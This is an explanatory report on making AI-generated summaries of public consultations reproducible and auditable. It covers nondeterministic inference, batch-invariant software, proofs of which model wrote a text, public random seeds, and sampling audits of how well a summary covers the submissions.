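Part of the variation is deliberate, since a language model usually draws each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token instead. Even then, the text often differs from run to run, because the calculated probabilities vary slightly.

They vary because of rounding. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately and round again after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In the number format that most programming languages use,

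(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A large model performs billions of additions for every token, and the tiny rounding errors usually make no difference. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, an error in the last digit can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

The order of the additions can change with the number of requests a server is handling, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the arithmetic differently for large and small batches. The essay rejects the common explanation that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the same multiplication on the same data, repeated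 1,000 times, gives exactly the same result. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two processors may share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d), but in a batch of four, one processor may add a, b, c and d in sequence. The council's summary can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

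Two things besides rounding can change the result. The council may feed in the submissions in a different order, which changes the model's input even if every submission stays the same. The model may also change. Providers announce new versions, but they sometimes alter how they run old ones too, in some cases by mistake. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the system from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The researchers also cite tests of companies that sold access to the same open model, Kimi K2. Some of these services were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version on a coarse measure of how the model used software tools.

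Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but not the other causes of different results between runs. Even a fixed version of a model may run on different machines from one request to the next. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it serves Claude on four families of chips, each with its own software.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much the output of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, varies when the same prompt is repeated. It sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The lab got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

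All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth on 11 May 1918. They then differed on the birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the texts first differed in how they stated the same fact. The essay doesn't report whether any of the 80 versions later contradicted one another.

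The researchers then replaced the parts of the software that add up long lists of numbers. The new versions are batch-invariant, meaning they group and add the numbers for a given request in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling. With these versions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Fixing the order slows the software because it can no longer divide the work in whatever way is fastest. In a separate test with a much smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

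Developers quickly adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) uses it to build a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. But the slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens a second. When one request required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens a second.

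Gond and colleagues instead generate the text quickly by the ordinary method, then recheck it in short stretches with a fixed order of additions. If a token doesn't match, the software goes back to that point and continues. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The approach works because mismatches are rare. When the researchers ran requests first alone and then on a busy server, the two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they matched at almost no positions.

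Zhao and colleagues instead pad each batch with dummy requests to a fixed size. One step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 32.6 with their method, which still produced identical output from run to run. They guarantee this only for the same hardware, software and number format, so an auditor who reruns a summary on a newer chip may get a different text even if nobody has done anything wrong.

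The loss of speed hardly matters for a consultation, because a ministry that processes 10,000 submissions once can let the job run overnight. A company serving millions of users may be unwilling to halve its capacity. A ministry that uses a closed model through the company's servers faces a bigger obstacle, because it can't choose the software that does the additions.

### How much the content varies

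Most readers of a summary want to know whether a second run would report the same concerns, and don't need it to produce identical text. There is less evidence on whether the concerns stay the same.

*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) tested three models on one long interview about art therapy. Each model extracted themes six times, with a different seed each time. Agreement between runs was high by the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.84. But Gemini's six "consensus themes" had a consistency of only 50% to 83%, which presumably means that each appeared in three to five of the six runs. If so, no theme appeared in every run, and a council that ran the model once could have missed any of them.

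These models are old now, and a single interview is a small test, but the lists of questions that GPT-4o wrote for Stanford's deliberative panels support the same conclusion. In one panel, roughly two in five of the lists failed the test for representation, so the order of the participants' questions and the random draws could determine whether a large group got a question on the list.

Researchers disagree about whether models favour submissions based on where they appear in the input. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the first article. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summaries of debates represented early and late speakers better than those in the middle, with every model tested except GPT-5. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice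 in Deliberations?* (2025), which used 500 or 1,000 public comments at a time, found no consistent advantage for any place in the order with either GPT-5-mini or an open Qwen model.

The study of public comments is the closest to a consultation, and its result is encouraging, but it averages over many summaries. If reshuffling the comments made one summary drop flooding and the next drop noise, no position in the order would have an advantage on average, but the order would still have determined what the council read.

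### Proving which model wrote a text

Even if the council names the model, the instructions and the seed when it publishes the summary, an outsider may doubt that this model wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that such doubts are reasonable because an intermediary service could have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker could have altered the text on its way to the user.

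If the model's weights are public, an outsider can run the aggregation again. With batch-invariant software and the same hardware, the new text should match the original exactly, and any difference needs an explanation.

If the machines differ, the outsider needs a check that tolerates rounding. Karvonen and colleagues use the way many programs draw tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, the program adds random noise to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The seed fixes the noise, so a verifier with the weights can reproduce it and calculate, for each token in the published text,

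gap = highest total of any token − total of the published token

The gap is zero if the verifier would have picked the same token, and it is usually small after a rounding difference. A different model or a wrong seed produces larger gaps, which raise the average. In tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a heavily compressed model. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a 700-word summary, which has only about 1,000, may be too short to reveal them.

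The verifier also has to decide how much variation to accept as legitimate. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted runs from several kinds of chip, they needed a few thousand tokens to detect even the larger faults in a model with 30 billion parameters, and their standard measure could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. If an official changed "oppose" to "support" in one sentence, one large gap among 1,000 tokens might barely change the average gap, so the auditor should also check the largest gaps.

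Some systems instead save a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. These records can reveal a substituted model within a few tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the records show only that the text and the calculations match. An official could write the summary by hand, run it through the right model and obtain a valid record.

### What cryptographic proofs cost now

All these checks require someone to have the weights, but a cryptographic proof can be checked without them. Whoever runs the model publishes a commitment to its weights, then provides a proof with each text that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof, even years later.

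Until recently such proofs looked impractical for long texts. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cited an estimate of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. That was probably far too high even then, because it multiplied the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, the number of tokens. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, treats the same measurements as covering 2,048 tokens in a single pass, with preparation needed only once per model. On that reading, the total is about half an hour.

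Solberg's own system, Sable, is much faster. On one graphics processor, it proves 4,096 tokens of the open model Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

Sable avoids the rounding problem by replacing the model's fractions with whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. This changes the model slightly. Its most probable next token matches the original's 86% of the time, and it scores 81.8% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A council would have to use this version from the start, because Sable can't produce such a proof afterwards for text generated by ordinary software.

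Anthropic's FlashProve, also from November 2026, handles a far larger model, the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, although only about 16 billion parameters are active per token. It also keeps the weights secret, which matters to companies that sell access to closed models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

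Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out limits that would matter for a summary. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers a single token. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It also doesn't check whether the model had finished, so a reply that someone cut short still passes. If a council deleted the last paragraph of its summary, which reported the objections, the proof would still be valid. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random draws. But it doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits only open models.

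| Method | Does the checker need the weights? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Yes | Slower software and matching hardware |
| Statistical check | Yes | Saving the seed, then one pass through the model |
| Sable | No | 41–50 times the original computing time |
| FlashProve | No | 70–95 times the original computing time |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster compromise, which commits to the whole calculation and then opens only sampled parts of it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system needed 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation.

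Sable is already affordable for labelling. If a ministry had a model label 10,000 responses one at a time, with 4,096 tokens per request including the instructions and the list of themes, the proofs would cost 6.4 cents each, or $640 in total. Proving four at a time, which Solberg also tested, would cut this to about $440 and take one processor about a week. Summarising all the responses at once is not yet feasible, because 10,000 responses of 100 words contain more than a million tokens, and Sable ran out of memory when Solberg tried a sequence of 32,000.

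Proofs could also help with silent changes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, if a company could prove which version is running, an auditor would know whether it is the one outsiders had evaluated.

### What a successful rerun shows

In the bypass consultation, 40 residents reject the road even with better drains. Suppose an official instructs the model to stress points of agreement, and the summary leaves those 40 out. If the council publishes the submissions, instructions, seed and software, an auditor can repeat the run and will get the same misleading summary every time.

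A tampered model passes a rerun test as easily as an untampered one, and a cryptographic proof wouldn't expose the tampering if it happened before the council published its commitment to the weights. Elections have the same problem. Rerunning the faulty New South Wales counting program on the Griffith ballots with the same seed would have repeated Rina Mercuri's defeat.

A rerun that produces a different result is weak evidence of error, because two summaries can differ in every sentence and both be faithful to the submissions. Under the definition of software independence, nearly any text a model writes is also an admissible outcome, so a mismatch doesn't show that the model couldn't have written the published text.

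A rerun checks whether the council followed the procedure it declared. It would expose a sentence that staff added by hand, an instruction missing from the published prompt or a switch to another model. For ISED's summary, a repeatable run would let outsiders tell the models' sentences from those that staff rewrote. A rerun wouldn't reveal that a council had tried 200 seeds and kept the summary it liked best, unless somebody else chose the seed.

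Repeatability also lets an auditor measure the effect of an instruction. The auditor can delete "stress the points of agreement", leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the 40 objectors now appear in the summary, the instruction is the likely reason they were missing. One pair of runs isn't quite enough to show this, because any change to the prompt can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and with it the text that follows. If the objectors appear in 18 of 20 runs without the instruction and two of 20 with it, the auditor has a strong case. The reruns only explain why the objectors were left out; the auditor knows from the submissions that they belonged in the summary.

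### Running it again with the submissions shuffled

An auditor can learn more about the content by changing something that shouldn't matter, most simply the order of the submissions. The council, or anyone with the submissions and access to the model, shuffles them and runs the whole procedure again, perhaps 20 times. Readers then note which claims appear in each summary.

If a claim appears in all n runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate of appearance is at least

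0.05^(1/n)

which is 86% for 20 runs and 97% for 100. Suppose "most residents oppose the road" appears in all 20 summaries, while "residents would accept the road with better drains" appears in nine. The second claim depends largely on chance, and the council shouldn't publish it as a finding until somebody has counted the submissions that support it. The same goes for rankings. If flooding comes first in 11 runs and noise in nine, the honest report is that the procedure can't separate them.

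It helps to vary one thing at a time. Changing only the seed shows how much the random draws affect the result, and changing only the order of the submissions shows how much that order matters. The auditor needs many shuffles here too, because any new order can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Running a different company's model shows whether the claim depends on the model. The auditor should also compare the published summary with the reruns. If it contains a claim that appears in none of the 20 reruns, the council should have to explain where the claim came from.

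Stability tests miss any mistake that every run makes. If a model's labelling errors put flooding at about 9% of responses when the true share is 5%, they will do so whatever order the model reads the responses in. Summaries of summaries can also leave out rarely mentioned themes, so a concern raised by 50 people out of 10,000 can be missing from every shuffled run, and an auditor who checked only stability would still rate the procedure highly.

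Taking a majority vote over many runs, much as the Department for Transport's tool does over several models' labels, has the same limit. It cancels out mistakes that vary from run to run but not those that recur in every run.

### When the model is no longer available

When a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer carry out most of these tests. They can't rerun the model, and a statistical check needs the weights, which only the company has. They also can't investigate questions that come up later. If a journalist discovers two years later that the prompt included an instruction to stress agreement, nobody outside the company can find out how the summary would have read without it. Running the prompt on a newer model shows how that model behaves, which may be quite different from how the original did.

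A cryptographic proof made during the original run could still be checked without the model's weights. But it would cover only that run, and no council could have ordered proofs for experiments it hadn't thought of.

The council could make the aggregation easier to repeat by using an open model and storing the weights with the exact software, though in ten years it may struggle to find the same chips. With a closed model, it could ask for a contract that requires the company to keep the model for a fixed period and rerun it for an auditor on request. The auditor would then have to trust the company to run the right model, or ask for a proof that it did.

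As long as the council has kept the submissions, people can check the published text without the model. They can count how many residents oppose the road, look for the 40 who reject it even with better drains, and compare both findings with the text. If a council can preserve only the model or the submissions, it should keep the submissions.

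## Public randomness for steps that involve chance

An auditor who reruns a council's summary and gets the same text still doesn't know whether the council tried 200 seeds before publishing. The same doubt hangs over every step that the council leaves to chance:

| Step left to chance | What a hand-picked draw could do to the bypass consultation |
|---|---|
| Who gets an invitation | Few letters reach the streets beside the planned road |
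| Which statements each participant sees | Hardly anyone gets to vote on the one about flooding |
| Order and batching of submissions | Complaints about noise fall a few to a batch, so no batch summary mentions them |
| The model's choice of tokens | The summary omits the 40 residents who reject the road even with better drains |
| Which records an auditor inspects | The sample misses every mislabelled submission |

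Any of these can also happen through bad luck. Outsiders can't tell whether bad luck or the council's choice caused the result unless the council shows that it had no way to choose.

### What a private seed allows

Suppose the council leader wants a summary in which residents welcome the road, and the model writes one in 1% of runs. If q is the share of runs that give the favoured result and k is the number of seeds someone tries, the chance of finding it at least once is

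1 − (1 − q)^k = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If a result appears in one run in 100, 300 tries have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. If it appears in one run in 1,000, the same chance takes about 3,000 tries.

Staff can bias a result without intending to. If they rerun the model whenever a draft "looks wrong" and stop when one looks right, they select for what they already expected. Making many drafts does not cause this bias if a rule published in advance picks among them and the seeds for all of them come from one public draw. For example, the rule could pick the best-scoring of 100 lists for a deliberative panel.

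### Fixing everything before the draw

To rule out a hand-picked seed, the council has to do things in this order:

1. It closes the consultation and publishes commitments to the submissions, code, prompts, settings and model version. It also announces when and how it will draw the seed.
2. It draws the seed in public.
3. It runs the aggregator once.
4. It publishes the result, whatever it is, along with the seed and everything it committed to, except text that privacy reserves for auditors.

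*Separate Random Number Generation from Correlated Sources* (2014) proposes an open lottery for allocating scarce goods. The organisers announce which future stretch of unpredictable public data they will use as the source of randomness, then publish the input files and the program so that anyone can recompute the winners.

If the seed is published before the inputs are final, the draw can't prevent staff from steering the result. Suppose staff still have to decide whether to merge or keep ten borderline duplicates. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible versions of the input file, and even a small change to the input can change the text the model produces. Staff who know the seed can try all 1,024 versions and will almost certainly find one that gives a result that had only a 1% chance under a random seed, and each decision about a duplicate would still look defensible by itself.

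A drawback of running the model only once is that, even without tampering, one run in 100 will produce the summary in which residents welcome the road. The council can prepare for this by announcing beforehand a test that the summary must pass, such as containing no claim that contradicts a hand count. If the summary fails, the council publishes it anyway and draws a new seed in public.

### Hidden repeats

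An operator can also make several commitments and reveal only the one with the most favorable draw. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, present NoCherry, a protocol that guards against this. They designed it mainly for owners of private AI tests who want to show outsiders a random sample of the questions, so applying it to consultations is an inference. The owner registers a commitment to every item with several independent servers. A public random value published a few seconds later determines the sample, and each server signs a receipt, so anyone can check that the owner revealed the right items.

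If one sample catches a problem with probability P, an owner who secretly draws g samples can avoid detection with probability 1 − P^g. When ten of 1,000 records are bad, a random sample of 100 misses all ten 35% of the time, but an owner who secretly draws five samples can show a clean one 88% of the time. With 50 bad records, the figures are 0.45% and 2.2%, so repeated draws help the owner most when few records are bad.

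Under NoCherry, the auditor fixes a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. This protection holds as long as one of the required servers is honest. The auditor also checks the servers' records directly, because otherwise an owner who disliked a draw could abandon it, blame a server fault and start again under a new name. Because these rules are strict, a real server fault can cause an honest audit to fail.

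A council that runs one consultation on a bypass could get much of this protection more simply by printing its commitment in the agenda of a public meeting a week before the draw.

### Seeds that several people make together

If residents don't trust the council to draw the seed, supporters and opponents of the road could make one together. Suppose five people take turns naming a number from 0 to 99, and the last two digits of the sum become the seed. The last person has heard the other four numbers, so they can pick one that produces any seed they like.

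The group can prevent this by having everyone commit to a number before anyone reveals one. But the last person to reveal can still work out the seed and, with access to the model, the summary it would produce. If they dislike the summary, they can refuse to reveal their number. Whether the group continues without them or starts again, they get a second draw, which raises a 1% chance of getting the summary they want to about 2%.

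Allies can do far more damage. If eight of them reveal their numbers last in a larger group, and the group continues without anyone who refuses to reveal, they can choose among 2^8 = 256 combinations of numbers to reveal. This raises their chance of getting the result they want from 1% to about 92%.

### Dice, the NIST beacon and drand

Officials in some election audits roll ten-sided dice in public, one roll for each digit of the seed. People in the room have to trust that nobody has tampered with the dice, and everyone else has to trust the witnesses or the video. A slightly loaded die does little harm, since someone trying to cheat would need to predict or control every digit, and 20 rolls allow 10^20 possible seeds.

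A randomness beacon publishes fresh random values on a schedule. NIST's beacon releases 512 random bits about once a minute. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that the owner of such a beacon, or anyone who breaks into its machine, could influence or predict the values. A British council consulting on a bypass could probably accept that risk, because NIST has no stake in the result. The risk may be greater for a US federal agency consulting on its own rule, because NIST is part of the same government.

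*Notes about the NIST Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Brandão, 2023) explains that users can depend less on NIST by combining several beacons, which NIST's format allows. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), which defines the format, was still a draft in January 2025.

The third source, drand, is run jointly by the members of the League of Entropy, a collaboration that supplies public randomness. *SoK* (2022), a survey of such systems, classifies drand as a threshold-signature system. Each operator holds a share of a private key. In every round, a minimum number of operators use their shares to sign a message together, and a short code computed from the signature becomes the random value. Anyone can check the signature with the group's public key. Each round has only one valid signature, so an operator can't change the value by refusing to take part,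 as the last contributor to a joint seed can. *Building Random, Fair, and Verifiable Games on Blockchain* (2023) explains that the values arrive on a fixed schedule, not on request. A council therefore can't ask for another one.

Users of drand have to trust that the number of colluding operators stays below the minimum needed to produce a value. A large enough group could compute future values early, and a council working with them could then adjust its inputs to suit a seed it already knew. The *security model* for drand also includes an assumption about how the operators compile the list of one another's public keys when they form the group.

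### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the algorithms. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US government bodies had referred only to "some cryptography currently in use".

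Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of many digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects other hints, including advice from the head of the internet company Cloudflare to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, also widely used, are affected.

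Rolling dice involves no cryptography, so the findings can't affect it. NIST's beacon signs its values, so a broken signature method could let someone pass off a false value as official, but no source reports a weakness in the beacon.

It is less clear whether the weakness affects drand. Its BLS signatures also use elliptic curves, though not the ones Valsorda lists. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) mentions BLS signatures among the methods that the weakness might or might not affect, and nothing public settles the matter. Anyone who could work out the group's private key could compute every future random value.

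NoCherry has a more direct problem if Valsorda is right, because its commitments and receipts carry Ed25519 signatures, which are on Valsorda's list. Anyone who could forge those signatures could forge a receipt.

A seed has to be unpredictable only until its release. If a council had to finalize its inputs before a draw in 2026, a weakness that someone first exploits in 2027 can't help the council rig that draw, provided that people kept copies of what the council published at the time.

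### Lotteries for citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy, are the closest working example of a public draw for a complicated choice. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), organisers first invite a random sample of people, but some groups accept much more often than others, so the volunteers are usually very unrepresentative. Organisers therefore use software, rather than a simple draw, to find panels that meet quotas, for example for age and region, and to choose among them, so a volunteer who wasn't selected would see only that a program had picked someone else.

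In a transparent lottery, the organisers publish a numbered list of panels that all meet the quotas, then draw one of the numbers in public. With 1,000 panels, three rolls of a ten-sided die are enough to choose one. A volunteer who counts their name on 100 of the panels can see that their chance of being selected is 10%.

A short list can't reproduce the software's original probabilities exactly. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes a rounding method by Flanigan and colleagues that builds a list of m panels of k people each and keeps every volunteer's chance of selection close to the original. The deviation is at most proportional to k/m, so making the list ten times as long reduces this limit to a tenth.

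The 2026 paper also proves a bound for a simpler method, in which the software draws the m panels independently. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, there is at least a 99% chance that nobody's probability of selection moves by more than 2.5 percentage points. This bound is a worst case, but a change of that size would be large for someone who started with a 10% chance.

Most of the randomness goes into making the list of possible panels. Publicly drawing one panel from a list of 10,000 adds only as much randomness as about 13 coin tosses, since log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3. *Maximally Random Sortition* points out that the procedure as a whole loses no randomness, because the software drew the list at random too. But volunteers don't see that earlier draw, so they have to trust whoever ran it unless it also uses a public seed.

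Counting how often each volunteer appears across the panels wouldn't expose every kind of rigging. If the volunteers were evenly split over a bypass, half the panels could consist entirely of supporters and the other half entirely of opponents, and everyone would still have the same chance of a seat.

### When chance is part of the counting rule

Jamroga and colleagues argue that random choices need to be made outside the software, for example by a public coin toss when two candidates tie, because one election can't show whether a program gave both candidates a chance. They leave open how to provide a random source that nobody can predict or influence.

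They also warn that chance may be part of the counting rule itself, with no clean way to separate the two. Their examples are the New South Wales count, which draws ballots at random partway through, and the D'Hondt method, which many European countries use to allocate parliamentary seats. D'Hondt is the weaker example because it needs chance only when parties tie for a seat.

Generating a summary with a language model resembles the New South Wales count because it involves many linked random draws, 1,000 of them for a summary of 1,000 tokens, so a single coin toss could not settle the result. A public seed avoids the practical difficulty of making every draw in public because it fixes them all at once, to the extent that the software is repeatable.

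A publicly drawn seed still gives the public less assurance than a coin toss, where everyone knows beforehand that heads means Alice. The software determines which summary a seed produces, and nobody in the room knows what seed 4817 will produce until the model runs. Hacked software could make nearly every seed produce the summary the hacker wanted.

### A fair draw from an unfair range

A public seed shows that nobody picked the draw, but not that the range of possible results was fair. Suppose a model is prompted to stress points of agreement, and 95 of every 100 seeds produce a summary that omits the 40 objectors. Even a carefully run public dice roll will probably select one of those 95 seeds. Similarly, a properly run lottery for invitations can't select residents of a new housing estate that is missing from the address list. Karamuk and colleagues state the same limit for NoCherry,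 which guarantees a fair sample of the items the owner committed to, but not that those were the right items.

The council could borrow a method from the assemblies to show how much the possible summaries vary. It could generate 1,000 summaries from publicly drawn seeds, publish them all, and roll dice a week later to choose the official one. Opponents of the road could search the whole set before the roll. If only 50 of the 1,000 summaries mentioned the 40 objectors, the opponents would have good evidence that the procedure was at fault, and could demand a new prompt before the official summary was chosen.

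## Checking coverage by sampling submissions

A council that rolls dice to choose its official summary can also use them to choose which submissions an auditor reads. The auditor wants to estimate the summary's coverage, which is the share of submissions whose content it reflects. An exact figure would require people to compare every submission with the summary. Election auditors have a similar problem with millions of ballots, and they can often confirm a winner by reading a few hundred. Their papers don't discuss summaries of opinion, so applying their method to coverage is an inference.

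### How a risk-limiting audit reaches its guarantee

Suppose voting machines report that Ana beat Ben with 60% of the votes. Officials draw paper ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. A ballot for Ana multiplies the score by 1.2, and a ballot for Ben multiplies it by 0.8. If the score reaches 20, the officials stop and Ana's win stands.

This method comes from *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, and Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020) lists the steps for a Californian county that tried it in 2018. The multipliers are twice the reported shares (2 × 0.6 and 2 × 0.4), and the target is 1 divided by the risk limit (1/0.05 = 20). If the first 150 ballots split 90 to 60, exactly as reported, the score passes the target:

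1.2^90 × 0.8^60 ≈ 20.5

Now suppose the machines were wrong and the two candidates tied. Half the ballots multiply the score by 1.2 and half by 0.8, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with £1 and stop if they reach £20. On average, they still have £1,000 between them. If more than 50 reached £20 on average, they alone would hold more than £1,000, which is impossible because nobody's money can fall below zero. The chance of the score reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. If Ben actually won, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is lower still. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) derives the guarantee from Ville's inequality, the general form of this argument. The guarantee holds even if officials check the score after every ballot.

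The sample alone can't correct a wrong result, so Orange County's protocol has officials count every ballot by hand if the score hasn't reached its target after 1,000 ballots. The hand count then replaces the reported result. If Ben really won, there is at most a 5% chance that the officials stop early and confirm Ana. Otherwise they count all the ballots and declare Ben the winner.

The method needs few ballots when the reported figures are right. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample size for past presidential contests in each state and found a median of 307 ballots. The method can require far more ballots when the reported winner is right but the margin is wrong. If Ana really won with 54% instead of the reported 60%, the score tends to fall, and officials may have to count every ballot to confirm a correct result. Stark's version avoids much of this extra counting by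 re-estimating the winner's share from the ballots already drawn. In some of his examples, it needs about 100,000 times fewer ballots.

### Fifty-nine submissions

To check a synthesis, the auditor draws submissions at random after the council has published it. Readers compare each submission with the synthesis and judge whether someone who read only the synthesis would learn that a respondent held that view. If a resident wrote that no drainage work could make the road acceptable, and the synthesis said only that residents wanted better drainage, the resident's view would count as missed.

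Let p be the share of all submissions that the synthesis misses. The chance that n random draws include none of them is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this chance to be at most 5% whenever p is 5% or more:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

If readers check a random sample of 59 submissions and find that the synthesis reflects all of them, the council can report with 95% confidence that the synthesis missed under 5% of submissions. Reporting "under 1%" requires a sample of 299, again with none missed. The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the share (0.05 or 0.01 here). The total number of submissions hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

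The auditor can allow for a few misses by drawing more submissions:

| Misses allowed | Draws for "under 5% missed" | Draws for "under 1% missed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor has to choose the row before drawing. Otherwise a council whose synthesis fails with 59 draws could keep asking for another 59 until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) analyses this error in reviews where software helps people search large collections of documents. Reviewers often re-estimate how much they have found after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. Lewis and colleagues prove that reviewers who do this have, on average, found less than they think.

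Revising a synthesis and testing it again creates the same problem. If a council tests ten drafts that each miss 5% of submissions, there is about a 39% chance that at least one passes. The council could guard against this by announcing a maximum of ten drafts and allowing each a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing, which takes 104 draws per draft instead of 59.

An auditor who wants to check the results after every draw could adapt Stark's score, which also works for elections where the winner needs more than a set share of the vote. Here the synthesis must reflect more than 95% of the submissions. If the auditor expects it to reflect 99%, each reflected submission multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04, and each missed one by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The score reaches 20 after 73 reflected submissions in a row, or after 113 draws if one early submission is missed. The auditor reads somewhat more submissions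 than the table requires but can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Such a sample would catch many of the faults in the bypass consultation. If 300 residents responded and the synthesis left out the 40 who reject the road even with better drains, a sample of 59 would include about eight of them. But if the same 40 were among 10,000 respondents, a sample of 59 would miss all of them 79% of the time.

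### Small groups and separate samples

Canada's AI consultation had about 11,300 participants. Suppose 56 of them, or 0.5%, shared a concern that the summary left out. The chance that 300 random draws include none of the 56 is about

(1 − 300/11,300)^56 ≈ 0.22

In more than a fifth of audits, readers would find no one from the group. Missing them wouldn't make the audit wrong, because "under 1% missed" allows for up to 112 people, twice the size of this group. The auditor would need about 590 draws for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The test for justified representation wouldn't protect them either, unless the result was a list of more than 200 items.

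Even when the sample includes one of the 56, a single missed point in 300 looks like a stray opinion. The auditor should treat it as a lead and search the other submissions for the same point.

Stratified sampling helps if the auditor can identify the groups beforehand. The auditor divides the submissions into strata, such as by district or language, and draws a separate sample from each. Suppose the council received 9,910 submissions online and 90 by post. A sample of 300 from the whole file would include about three letters, and 6% of such samples would include none. If the auditor instead draws 40 of the letters and readers find them all in the synthesis, the council can be 95% confident that the synthesis missed fewer than five of the 90. Separate results also reveal a high miss rate in one stratum that the overall rate would hide. A synthesis that missed 1% of the online submissions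 and half of the letters would have missed only 1.4% overall.

Checking many strata doesn't require a stricter limit on each test's chance of error if the council approves the synthesis only when every stratum passes. A synthesis that misses too much in one stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so it has at most a 5% chance of approval. Stark uses the same reasoning for elections with several losing candidates.

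But the 56 Canadians may have had nothing in common except their concern. A model could group submissions by content, creating strata that addresses and languages wouldn't reveal. The auditor wouldn't have to trust the model, because people would still judge the sampled submissions and every submission would have a chance of selection. Poor grouping would make the audit less efficient but wouldn't invalidate its guarantee.

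### Discarded documents in lawsuits

American lawyers have used samples like this for years. Before a trial, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case. With millions of emails to search, lawyers use keywords or software to pick out the likely ones and set the rest aside. The documents set aside are called the null set, and the share of them that are relevant is the elusion.

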